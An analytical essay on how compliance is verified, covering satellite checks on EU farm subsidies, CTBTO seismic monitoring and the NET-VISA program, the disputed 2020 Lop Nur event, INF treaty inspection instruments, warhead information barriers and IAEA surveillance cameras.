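Irish farmers answered 85% of the 5,589 warnings that the department sent in 2025. This response rate is evidence that the procedure works, but farmers whose payments depend on their answers may reply without liking the system. The Commission's consultation on the 2026 changes provides little more evidence of acceptance. It drew six responses, two of them from farmers' associations, and most respondents welcomed the reduction in visits.

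The photographs move some of the inspector's work to the farmer. For one Irish environmental payment, farmers must photograph their mown meadows on the day of mowing or within five days, according to the Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's *Monitoring of eligibility for Late Meadow Bonus payment*. Under the 2022 regulation, where only photographs could show that a farmer had met a condition, agencies were to treat a missing photograph as a failure to meet it. After farmers protested across Europe in early 2024, the EU adopted a package of simplifications that included changes to the photograph requirements, according to the EU CAP Network's *Thematic Group on Effective Approaches for Simplification within the CAP* (2025). The package also exempted farms under 10 hectares from controls and penalties under a separate set of environmental and other standards.

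Farmers also object to the surveillance. A farmer who once had about a one in twenty chance of a visit now has all her land observed all year. The Irish Farmers Journal calls the system "the eye in the sky" in *What is the eye in the sky doing in 2025* (2025). The satellite images reveal little about her private life, since each pixel covers 100 square metres and cannot show a person, but a photograph from her phone can reveal much more.

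### Why a field is easier to check than a fishing boat

Farmers give the agency a map of their fields, unlike skippers, who don't tell the coast guard in advance where they will fish. The software therefore only has to test a specific claim about a known, fixed piece of land, and it has months of images to do so.

The agency's task is also easier because it is paying out money. Panama had to prove that boats had fished illegally before it could punish them, but a paying agency can withhold a subsidy because the applicant has not shown that she qualifies. She wants the money, so she has good reason to supply the missing evidence. If the agency is wrong, she can usually prove it with a phone in a few minutes.

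Spoofing the satellites would be expensive, because a farmer would have to make three hectares look like beans from spring to autumn, and the easiest way to do that is to grow them. Faking a photograph is more practical, since she could give her phone a false position and photograph a neighbour's crop. But she would have to do this after satellite images had already given officials a reason to doubt her field, and an inspector might still come.

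Fraud is more likely to succeed when applicants report the crop correctly but lie about their right to claim for the land. In 2025 European prosecutors were investigating subsidies in Greece for pasture that the applicants allegedly neither owned nor leased. A satellite can confirm that such land is pasture, but the agency has to check ownership or lease documents to confirm that the applicant can claim for it.

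## Seismic monitoring of the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. An underground test lasts less than a second, and often only vibrations in the rock reach the outside world. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna records these vibrations through its worldwide International Monitoring System. The CTBTO (2026) lists 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. About half of the planned facilities are seismic stations. The others detect sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, or radioactive material.

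The network operates even though the treaty is not yet in force. So far 187 states have signed it, but it takes effect only once 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

### From a vibration to a list of events

At each station, software divides the average strength of the vibration over a short period by the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio crosses a threshold. Many stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Combining their recordings improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of up to the square root of the number of seismometers, so 16 give at most a fourfold improvement. Small differences in when a wave reaches each seismometer also show which direction it came from.

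The next step is to work out which detections at different stations came from the same event. A program from the 1990s called Global Association divides the Earth's surface into a grid and tests which detections could have come from each cell. It produces a first list of events within an hour, a second after four hours and a third after six.

Analysts then correct the third list by deleting false events, separating events that the program merged, and adding events it missed. Between 2018 and 2021 they confirmed about 134 events a day, nearly all of them earthquakes. The stricter list that goes to governments, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, includes an event only if at least three of the main seismic stations contributed enough good measurements.

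The three-station rule keeps the analysts' workload manageable. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so lowering the limit from magnitude 4 to 2.75 would give the analysts about 18 times as many events to review.

### How NET-VISA works

NET-VISA is a newer program for matching detections to events. The CTBTO and outside computer scientists began the project in 2009. It uses Bayes' rule:

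P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The left side is the probability that a particular set of events happened, given everything the stations detected. The right side multiplies the prior probability of those events (how plausible they were before the detections) by the probability of the detections if those events had happened.

The prior comes mainly from a map of ten years of earthquakes, because most new events happen where earlier ones did. A country could test a bomb anywhere, so the developers also gave every place on Earth a small probability.

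To calculate how well an event explains the detections, NET-VISA needs three things for each station: the wave's expected travel time, known from models of the Earth's interior, and how far real arrivals tend to stray from it; the station's chance of detecting an event of that size at that distance; and how often the station registers noise. The program re-estimates these station statistics every week from the previous 60 days of the analysts' list, and this is the part of it that counts as machine learning.

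For a single candidate event, a simplified version of the calculation is

score = *ρ* × (product of *d* *f*(*r*) / *λ* over the stations that detected it) × (product of 1 − *d* over those that did not).

*ρ* is the prior probability, *d* is the station's chance of detecting the event, and *λ* is its rate of stray detections per second. The error *r* is the difference between the actual and predicted arrival times, and *f*(*r*) = e<sup>−|*r*|/*s*</sup> / 2*s* gives how common an error of that size is at a station whose errors are typically about *s* seconds. A score above 1 means the event is a better explanation than noise.

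The program first treats each detection as the first wave of a candidate event. It then reassigns detections among the candidates and tries 100 random changes to each candidate's position, depth, time and magnitude, keeping the best. After repeating these two steps, it deletes the candidates that explain the data no better than noise does.

### An example with three stations

Suppose an event of a certain size occurs in one patch of ground about once every million seconds, or 12 days. The prior probability of an event in any particular second is then one in a million. Suppose also that each of three stations registers a stray signal about once every 1,000 seconds, and that *s* is one second.

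| Station | Chance of detecting the event | Arrival error | Factor in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 s | 273 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 s | 147 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 s | 246 |

The three factors multiply to about 9.9 million. Multiplying that by the prior of one in a million gives a score of about 9.9, so a real event is about ten times as probable as three stray signals that happen to fit.

If station C had detected nothing, its factor would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The score would drop to 0.016, and the program would treat the other two signals as noise. Global Association does not use missing detections this way when it locates an event.

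The prior can also decide the result. If the patch produced such an event only once in three years, the score would be about 0.1 even with all three detections, and the program would reject the event. The real program also compares the direction and strength of the signals, so it has more evidence that could outweigh a low prior.

Because the program lowers an event's score when its location is unusual, it could miss a test in a place without earthquakes. For North Korea's 2013 test, the location took only 12.7 points off a score of more than 800, on the program's logarithmic scale. But that explosion was large and many stations detected it. A state trying to hide a test would produce a weak event, perhaps with only three or four detections, and its score would be much lower, so a similar deduction would be more likely to make the program reject it.

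### Fewer misses

In early tests, the developers ran NET-VISA and the older Global Association program on the same detections and compared the results with the analysts' list. NET-VISA missed about 50% fewer events, and a later version missed about 60% fewer. A separate check used events that other seismologists had located to within 5 kilometres. NET-VISA found more of these than either Global Association or the analysts, so its advantage did not come only from imitating the analysts it learned from.

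Analysts then examined events that only NET-VISA had proposed.

| Test | Candidates | Confirmed as real | Met the bulletin's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days, compared with the finished list | 116 | 42 | 6 |
| Five days, after removing the extra events that analysts had found by scanning | 177 | 75 | 33 |

In July 2017 NET-VISA began producing its own list of events alongside the standard one, and since January 2018 all analysts have reviewed its additional candidates. Between July 2018 and July 2019 its list contained 86% of the events in the final bulletin, compared with 70% for the older program. NET-VISA therefore missed 55% fewer events, which is close to the early results. The comparison may slightly overstate NET-VISA's advantage because the bulletin included events that analysts had accepted from its list.

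The effect on the finished product was much smaller. In the 1,200 days after the change, analysts confirmed 4.6% more events than in the 1,200 days before, or about seven more a day. They had already been finding by hand many of the events that the older program missed.

NET-VISA remains a supplement. In June 2023, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still testing a version that could run the whole process (*Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, 2023). NET-VISA's events are added to the standard lists, according to *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025). But *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) still describes Global Association as the program that compiles the list analysts start from.

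Weekly retraining was one obstacle, because experts feared that a training error could interrupt the daily work. Shashkin and colleagues instead tried station statistics drawn from about ten years of data, and compared the two versions on events from 13 May to 8 July. With the ten-year statistics, the overlap (the share of the analysts' events that the program found) rose from 0.770 to 0.780, and the mismatch (a combined error score) fell from 0.233 to 0.228. At 134 events a day, the higher overlap means the program found one or two more events daily. The gain is small and comes from one eight-week trial, but the main purpose was stability, and the trial suggests that greater stability need not reduce accuracy.

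### Why one miss counts as much as ten false alarms

The mismatch score gives a missed event about ten times the weight of a false one. Shashkin and colleagues explain that missing a real event can be far worse than including a few uncertain ones. Analysts delete the false events they receive, but they may never see a missed one because they do not search all the remaining signals by hand.

Under this weighting, leaving out a candidate that has probability *q* of being real carries an expected penalty of 10*q*, and including it carries an expected penalty of 1 − *q*. Including it is better whenever *q* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. In the two tests with analysts, 36% and 42% of NET-VISA's extra candidates were real, so showing them was easily worthwhile.

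The ratio is acceptable for a system that sorts signals when people can correct its mistakes. Using such a system to accuse a state of a nuclear test would be reckless, because tests are so rare that most of the accusations would be false.

The CTBTO has little experience with real violations. The only nuclear tests that any state has declared this century are North Korea's six, and the network detected all of them. The first, in 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1. These successes are poor evidence of how well the network would detect a smaller explosion that a state tried to hide.

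### Two signals near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty. DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the rock.

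His colleague Christopher Yeaw said on 17 February that a CTBTO station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had registered a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time (Hudson Institute, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw*, 2026, transcript). Makanchi is about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Yeaw saw very little possibility that the event was anything but "a singular explosion". He said it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast, in which many charges go off in quick succession. In a later speech in Geneva he called it "a probable explosion", according to WTOP.

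The CTBTO's account changed over those eleven days. In October, the CTBTO (2025) had said that its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". On 6 February it said the network could detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the day in question. On 17 February it reported two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level, and said it could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone.

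The two February statements are compatible if 500 tonnes is a threshold for identifying an event as an explosion, because the network can detect a much smaller event without enough evidence to classify it. But the first statement gave readers the impression that nothing had happened, and the October 2025 claim was wrong.

*China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports the ambassador's view that the statement of 6 February "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless. The statement does not show this, because a network that cannot identify tests below 500 tonnes cannot rule them out. China also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had ordered new testing "on an equal basis" with other countries in October 2025, so the United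 States did have a stake in whether the accusation was true. That is a reason to examine the evidence closely, but not proof that it is false.

### What one station can show

Seismologists compare compressional and shear waves to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, in which the rock moves back and forth along the wave's path. An earthquake is mostly a sideways slip along a fault, so it usually produces stronger shear waves, in which the rock moves across the path.

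NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors seismic events, also found the 9:18 signal. Its compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves. In OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, confirms that this ratio fits an explosion but cautions that the signal was weak and came from one station. An earthquake sends out shear waves unevenly, so a single station can lie in a direction that receives few of them. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Its analysis is a second opinion on the same recording, like the reviewer's second look at Hansenn's photograph.

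More data can make an event easier to identify. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examines a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur whose waves were about 100 times as large as those of the 2020 event. Recordings from across central Asia looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests.

The location is also uncertain. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, notes that the CTBTO's coordinates are well over 100 kilometres from the test site, while *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, places the event beneath the site. SWP also interprets the second signal as a cavity collapsing after the blast. *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (Richard Stone, Science, 2026) says that a collapse could explain such a pair of signals, but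 so could two earthquakes. The CTBTO's positions for the two signals are about 59 kilometres apart. A cavity collapses where the explosion made or damaged it, so either the positions are wrong by tens of kilometres or the second signal was not a collapse. Large position errors are quite likely with only one good station, so the distance from the test site is also weak evidence against a Chinese test.

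The CTBTO's bulletin for that day lists neither signal. The only event it lists in the surrounding region occurred at 10:38 and had a magnitude of 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong to mistake for a hidden test. To look for smaller events, Kitov compared three days of data with the recorded waves of 76 earlier events. This method can detect a weak signal that noise hides from the usual detector, provided the signal has the same shape as an earlier one, and it can lower the detection threshold about tenfold.

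Kitov found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the working day and near places with earlier activity, so mining and other industry are the most likely causes. No analyst had reviewed them, and Kitov does not single out one at 9:18. The 76 templates came from events recorded since 2003, and China's last known test was in 1996, so none came from a known Chinese test. Templates from old nuclear tests might work better. Liang cites a 2020 report by two experts at a US weapons laboratory, who thought such templates might reveal new explosions as small as a few tonnes at the same sites.

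### How much a cavity could hide

A standard formula for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. By this formula, 500 tonnes gives a magnitude of 4.2, and magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes. Osugi reports that NORSAR put the yield at 3 to 15 tonnes. These figures assume that the explosive was in close contact with the rock. If it was in a cavity, the true yield could have been much larger.

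The effect depends on the shape of the cavity and the type of rock. Kitov gives a reduction factor of 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which gives factors of 20 to 40 for cavities in rock and 70 for the best result on record, in salt. The table applies these factors to NORSAR's range.

| Setting | Reduction in apparent yield | Possible true yield |
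|---|---|---|
| No cavity | None | 3 to 15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 15 to 150 tonnes |
| Cavity in rock | 20 to 40 times | 60 to 600 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt | 70 times | 210 to 1,050 tonnes |

The recording is therefore compatible with an explosion of anywhere from 3 tonnes to more than 1,000. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the geology suits decoupling because the site is in a salt lake, but Liang points out that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock.

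SWP starts from an apparent yield of 10 tonnes, multiplies it by 20 to 40, and argues that a true yield of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion. This reasoning is partly circular, because the yield is that large only if China used a cavity, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that it was hiding a nuclear test. Without a cavity, a chemical explosion of a few tonnes would be enough to produce the signal, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told Science. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but thinks governments should take the accusation seriously, because China has strong reasons to test and has offered no convincing alternative explanation.

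According to Kitov, hiding a 1,000-tonne explosion by decoupling takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means excavating some 33,500 cubic metres of rock. Radioactive gas can escape through cracks, but nobody has announced finding any from this event. Rodgers and Bermudez saw no significant change at the northern tunnel area between satellite images of 26 March and 25 June 2020. They caution that Lop Nur is large and that a test could have left no visible trace.

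The public evidence makes an explosion plausible but doesn't establish that it was nuclear or even that it happened at Lop Nur. The United States may have better evidence, such as intercepted conversations or samples collected by aircraft, that could settle questions seismology can't, but it has released nothing of that kind.

China probably has useful data too. The seismologist Paul Richards of Columbia University told *Science* that China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers, mostly closed to outsiders, whose recordings could resolve the matter. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites a 2020 report in which the United States accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors.

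The dispute has also led to new experiments. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a muffled nuclear explosion. Scientists can use such an experiment to compare a known yield with the signal it produces, but the results may not apply to the different rock in western China.

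### Three inspections or seven

If the treaty were in force, a state could demand an explanation from China or request an on-site inspection with instruments that detect cavities and radioactive traces. Even then, the CTBTO would only supply evidence, because the treaty leaves the final judgement of an event to its member states. For now, the United States and China have to deal with each other directly. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they have been holding quiet talks.

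In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy, and the Americans worried that too few visits would let cheating go undetected.

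Daley describes the Soviet and American figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Seismology could not have produced either figure. If it had left 100 suspicious events a year unexplained, inspectors choosing at random would have visited 3% of them under the Soviet offer and 7% under the American one. They would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, but no calculation could determine how small the remaining risk had to be. The two sides had other disagreements and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

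The same question applies to the 500-tonne threshold today. According to the National Academies report that Liang cites, undetected explosions below 100 tonnes could help a state test the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield ones, and those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help it improve its warhead designs. Yeaw cites a former head of a US weapons laboratory, who told the Senate in 1999 that obeying a strict ban while rivals tested undetected would put the country at an "intolerable disadvantage". SWP, by contrast, concludes that China would gain more than the United States if both resumed testing openly, because the United States has conducted 1,054 tests and China 45.

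Rodgers and Bermudez suggest a fallback in case the United States insists on testing. The nuclear powers could permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, and monitor them openly. That would bring the legal limit closer to what the network can verify, but it would also allow some of the explosions the treaty was meant to end.

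## Instruments and cameras in nuclear inspections

A seismometer can record a nuclear test from another country, but inspectors checking missiles or uranium usually have to bring equipment into places that few of the host state's own citizens may enter. The host must first accept each instrument. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It left unusually detailed records of how two hostile states managed such inspections.

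### One warhead or three

The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. Both travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, and the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. Opening every canister would have revealed any hidden SS-20s, but would also have let the Americans study a modern missile the treaty did not cover.

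The Soviet Union agreed instead to let inspectors measure neutrons from outside the canister, according to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of an official US history. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that no other verification measure in the treaty dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons.

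The inspectors first needed reference readings, so in the summer of 1989 an American team measured missiles of both types. That December, the two governments set out the method in a *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The Soviets presented nine canisters of each type and the Americans chose two. The teams took readings at 57 points on a half-metre grid below each canister, and at other points above and beside it. The Americans then chose one canister of each type for the Soviets to open, which confirmed that the reference missiles were of the right types.

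A later inspection had five steps.

1. The inspectors calibrate the detector with a standard neutron source.
2. They choose up to ten points below the canister and up to four along the top, and take two readings at each. If the two differ by more than 30%, they take a third.
3. They compare each result with the SS-25 benchmark for the same point.
4. If every result is within 50% of the benchmark, they accept the missile as permitted. If any result is not, the Soviets open the canister.
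5. After measuring every canister at the base, the inspectors choose one for the Soviets to open anyway.

A margin of 50% is wide, but the detector only had to distinguish one warhead from three. A false alarm also did little harm, since at worst a canister had to be opened.

The greater danger was that inspectors would miss an SS-20. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, a group of American and Soviet scientists, calculated that neutron counters can detect ordinary warheads from tens of metres away, but only if the warheads are unshielded. Someone trying to cheat could have packed neutron-absorbing material around an SS-20's warheads until the readings looked right, though the shielding would have had to work at whichever points the inspectors chose to measure.

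Opening one canister at random on each visit guarded against a disguise that good. Suppose one of nine canisters at a base held a perfectly disguised SS-20. Each visit would have a one in nine chance of exposing it, and six visits would have a chance of 1 − (8/9)<sup>6</sup>, or about 51%. If three of the nine were disguised, six visits would have a 91% chance of exposing at least one. The method could therefore easily miss a single hidden missile, but it would probably catch cheating on a scale that mattered militarily.

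The Soviets worried that the detector might collect more than a count of neutrons. The Americans had to bring three detectors, and the Soviets chose one to buy and examine at home. They then had 30 days to decide whether to allow that type of detector. They could also partly dismantle the other two while the Americans watched, and the Americans could test them afterwards to make sure they still worked. Between inspections, the detectors stayed in the Soviet Union, in containers with American seals, inside a store that neither side could open alone.

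Rigging a detector was risky because the Soviets could choose any of the three to take home. If the Americans had hidden a recorder in one, the Soviets would have had a one in three chance of choosing it. The equipment was also simple, consisting of neutron detectors, electronic counters and items such as a tape measure, a tripod and programmable calculators. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the detector as a successful precedent and stress that trained experts could check its measurements independently.

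Both countries kept using the method after the last INF missiles were gone. Sandia Lab News reports that they approved the same equipment for two later treaties, START and New START, where inspectors used it to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. The START rules, in the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, again required the inspecting side to hand over a set of the equipment for the host to buy or examine.

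### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union assembled SS-25s at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, in a plant that had also made SS-20s. Under the treaty, up to 30 American inspectors could live at the gate and check what left, but they could not go inside. A Soviet team did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another part of the US history, gives the most useful difference, the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25. The Americans could have eight canisters opened each year. They built CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar, to check the others. Each pixel of its image covered about 7 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference spanned about 28 pixels.

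The Soviets feared that the image would reveal other details and that powerful X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel. The memorandum therefore limited the picture to the second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. It also excluded a band 139 centimetres wide along the middle of the missile. This left only the top and bottom edges of the stage visible, which was enough to measure its length but not to study the inside of the motor.

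Each side had ways to check that the other kept to this.

| Soviet protections | American protections |
|---|---|
| Soviet staff marked where the beam had to start and stop, and could shield the rest of the missile | Inspectors ran the machine and controlled the railcar's movement |
| Radiation sensors on the railcar showed where the X-rays had fallen | Inspectors could calibrate the machine every day |
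| If the image covered too much, inspectors had to erase it and scan again | If the image was too poor, they could check the machine and scan again |
| If the machine broke down and nobody could fix it within four hours, the railcar could leave | This did not apply if the Soviets had caused the fault |

Both sides signed two paper copies of every image. Neither could later produce a different picture and pass it off as the agreed one.

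Despite the memorandum, a dispute broke out ten weeks later. In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready, but the Soviets still objected to its safety, how it stored data on magnetic tape, and how the two sides would operate it. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it. The two sides moved it into a building at the gate and guarded it together for eight days while their governments argued.

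Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, describes the wait in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015). The plant's fines for late delivery had reached $27,000, and its staff asked half-jokingly whether the Americans would help pay. On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister at the Americans' request. The inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, consistent with an SS-25 rather than an SS-20, which had two. The railcar then left without a scan, and two more followed that day.

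The US secretary of state formally protested, but Washington classed the incident as an "ambiguity" and not a violation. Experts from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the operating procedures. By the end of March the machine was scanning railcars.

The dispute stayed manageable because the inspectors had the right to have the canister opened and could identify the missile inside without CargoScan. If CargoScan had been the only permitted check, the United States would have had to either accept the Soviet description of the missile or accuse the Soviet Union of a breach.

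### Proving that a warhead is real

These instruments checked missiles. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need more intrusive measurements, because a state could hand over a fake and keep the real warhead. But a measurement good enough to expose a fake would usually also reveal how the real warhead works.

The usual proposal is an information barrier. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes it as a layer of electronics or software that hides the secret measurement and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". The device might test for a property, such as the presence of plutonium, or compare the object with a template, which is a warhead that both sides accept as real. The inspectors could obtain a template by taking a warhead from a randomly chosen missile on active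 duty.

The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing and the inspector that it does not show "pass" for a fake, but most steps that reassure one side alarm the other.

| Arrangement | Whom it reassures | The other side's problem |
|---|---|---|
| The host builds the device | Host | The host may have added a secret way to produce a "pass" |
| The inspector builds it | Inspector | It may contain a hidden recorder or transmitter |
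| The host keeps it after the measurement | Host | The inspector cannot check whether anyone altered it |
| The inspector examines it after the measurement | Inspector | It may still hold secret data |
| It shows only "pass" or "fail" | Host | The inspector has little output in which to notice a fault |

One compromise is for both sides to build the equipment together. The UK government requires both sides to approve any equipment, which must be limited to agreed tasks and unable to acquire sensitive information. Britain and Norway built two prototypes to a joint design in 2009, one in each country, and a second joint system followed in 2010, the UK government (2012) told a meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An earlier project by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also developed an information barrier, but the project ended in 2002 without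 any state putting one into use.

Part of the difficulty lies in how hosts and inspectors work together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which American and British teams played host and inspector. Friction soon developed because the inspectors had not expected to have to justify particular checks on the equipment. Rival countries could expect more friction than these two close allies had.

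The chips are harder to inspect. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, point out that an information barrier is likely to contain circuits with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. The INF approach of taking one unit home and dismantling it is therefore no longer enough to establish what the chip will do. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger.

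Kowitt and colleagues removed the digital electronics altogether. Their device, which they tested at a US national laboratory, fires a pulse of neutrons through the object at a detector. Neutrons with more energy travel faster, so a neutron's arrival time shows its energy. Over two metres, a 10-electronvolt neutron takes about 46 millionths of a second and a 1-electronvolt neutron about 145. Each type of uranium absorbs neutrons at particular energies, so fewer arrive at the corresponding times.

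A full record of neutron arrival times could reveal secrets, so the circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows and shows the totals on a row of lights. A uranium foil, whose thickness the inspectors do not know, also sits in the beam. The inspectors can compare the counts for two objects but cannot deduce the design from the counts.

The circuit has about 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test on a bench. Signals that might contain secrets pass through only 15 of them. The test used plates of highly enriched uranium in place of a real warhead and plates of depleted uranium in place of a fake, and the device told them apart.

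This is a modest advance on the problem of uninspectable chips. A warhead is far more complicated than a plate, and a clever fake would be harder to detect than depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a rigged part during manufacture or shipping. They also haven't worked out how to check the detector, its power supply and its cables, any of which could be a better place to cheat than the circuit.

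### Cameras that run between visits

The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. States declare what nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check the declarations. Because inspectors cannot be everywhere, the agency also keeps cameras running at many sites.

A typical camera might be aimed at a pool of used reactor fuel. Seals on its housing show whether anyone has opened it, and the camera signs each image cryptographically. If it takes a picture every five minutes, an inspector who returns after 90 days has 25,920 images to review, and a crane lifting a fuel cask out of the pool might appear in only a dozen of them.

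Review software has long flagged frames where part of the scene changes, but it also flags passing workers and flickering lights. The agency has been developing machine learning that recognises objects such as casks, which should leave fewer frames to review. An inspector then compares the movements in the pictures with those the operator declared. Moving a cask is normal at a nuclear plant, so only an undeclared movement needs an explanation.

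Few public figures show how often such software errs in working plants, partly because the agency keeps the images confidential. The agency would need to know the share of whole cask movements that the model misses, which cannot be calculated from an error rate for single frames alone. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless frames, the inspector would have about 260 extra pictures to look at, which might take ten minutes. If it also missed a tenth of the frames that show a cask, and its errors were independent, it would almost never miss all twelve frames of one movement. But a dirty lens or an unfamiliar type of cask could cause the same error in all twelve.

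A model can only review pictures that the IAEA receives. In February 2021 Iran stopped sharing the recordings from some of the agency's cameras. The cameras kept running, and Iran promised to hand over the recordings if the United States lifted sanctions. That June an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras, and the agency never recovered that camera's recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras, and the IAEA could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made.

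Restoring the cameras later would not have filled this gap. Inspectors can count the centrifuges in a declared hall, but without a continuous record they cannot tell whether Iran made others and took them elsewhere. The loss became more serious in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and IAEA inspectors left the country. The agency estimated that just before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Satellites could photograph the damaged buildings and tunnel entrances, but not how much of the uranium was still inside.

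Cameras also cover only the places a state has declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA's older inspection system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites. The best-known case is Iraq, which came close to building a bomb despite inspections. States then gave the agency wider powers, and Baker knows of no major failure where those powers applied. That record is encouraging, but it would not include undiscovered violations.

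### Whose inspectors

The inspectors at Votkinsk worked for the rival government, while those in Iran worked for an international institution. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a short study published by Uppsala University, counts how often treaties use each arrangement. It covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements dating from 1959 to 2015.

| Who inspects | Agreements between two parties | Agreements among several |
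|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 of 61 (95%) | 53% |
| A body the treaty created | 5% for both kinds of institution | 26% |
| An existing outside body | | 21% |

Two rival states have good reason to prefer their own inspectors. Each trusts its own staff, and each can respond to mistreatment of its inspectors by restricting the other's. Reciprocity works less well in agreements among many states, most of which could not afford to inspect all the others.

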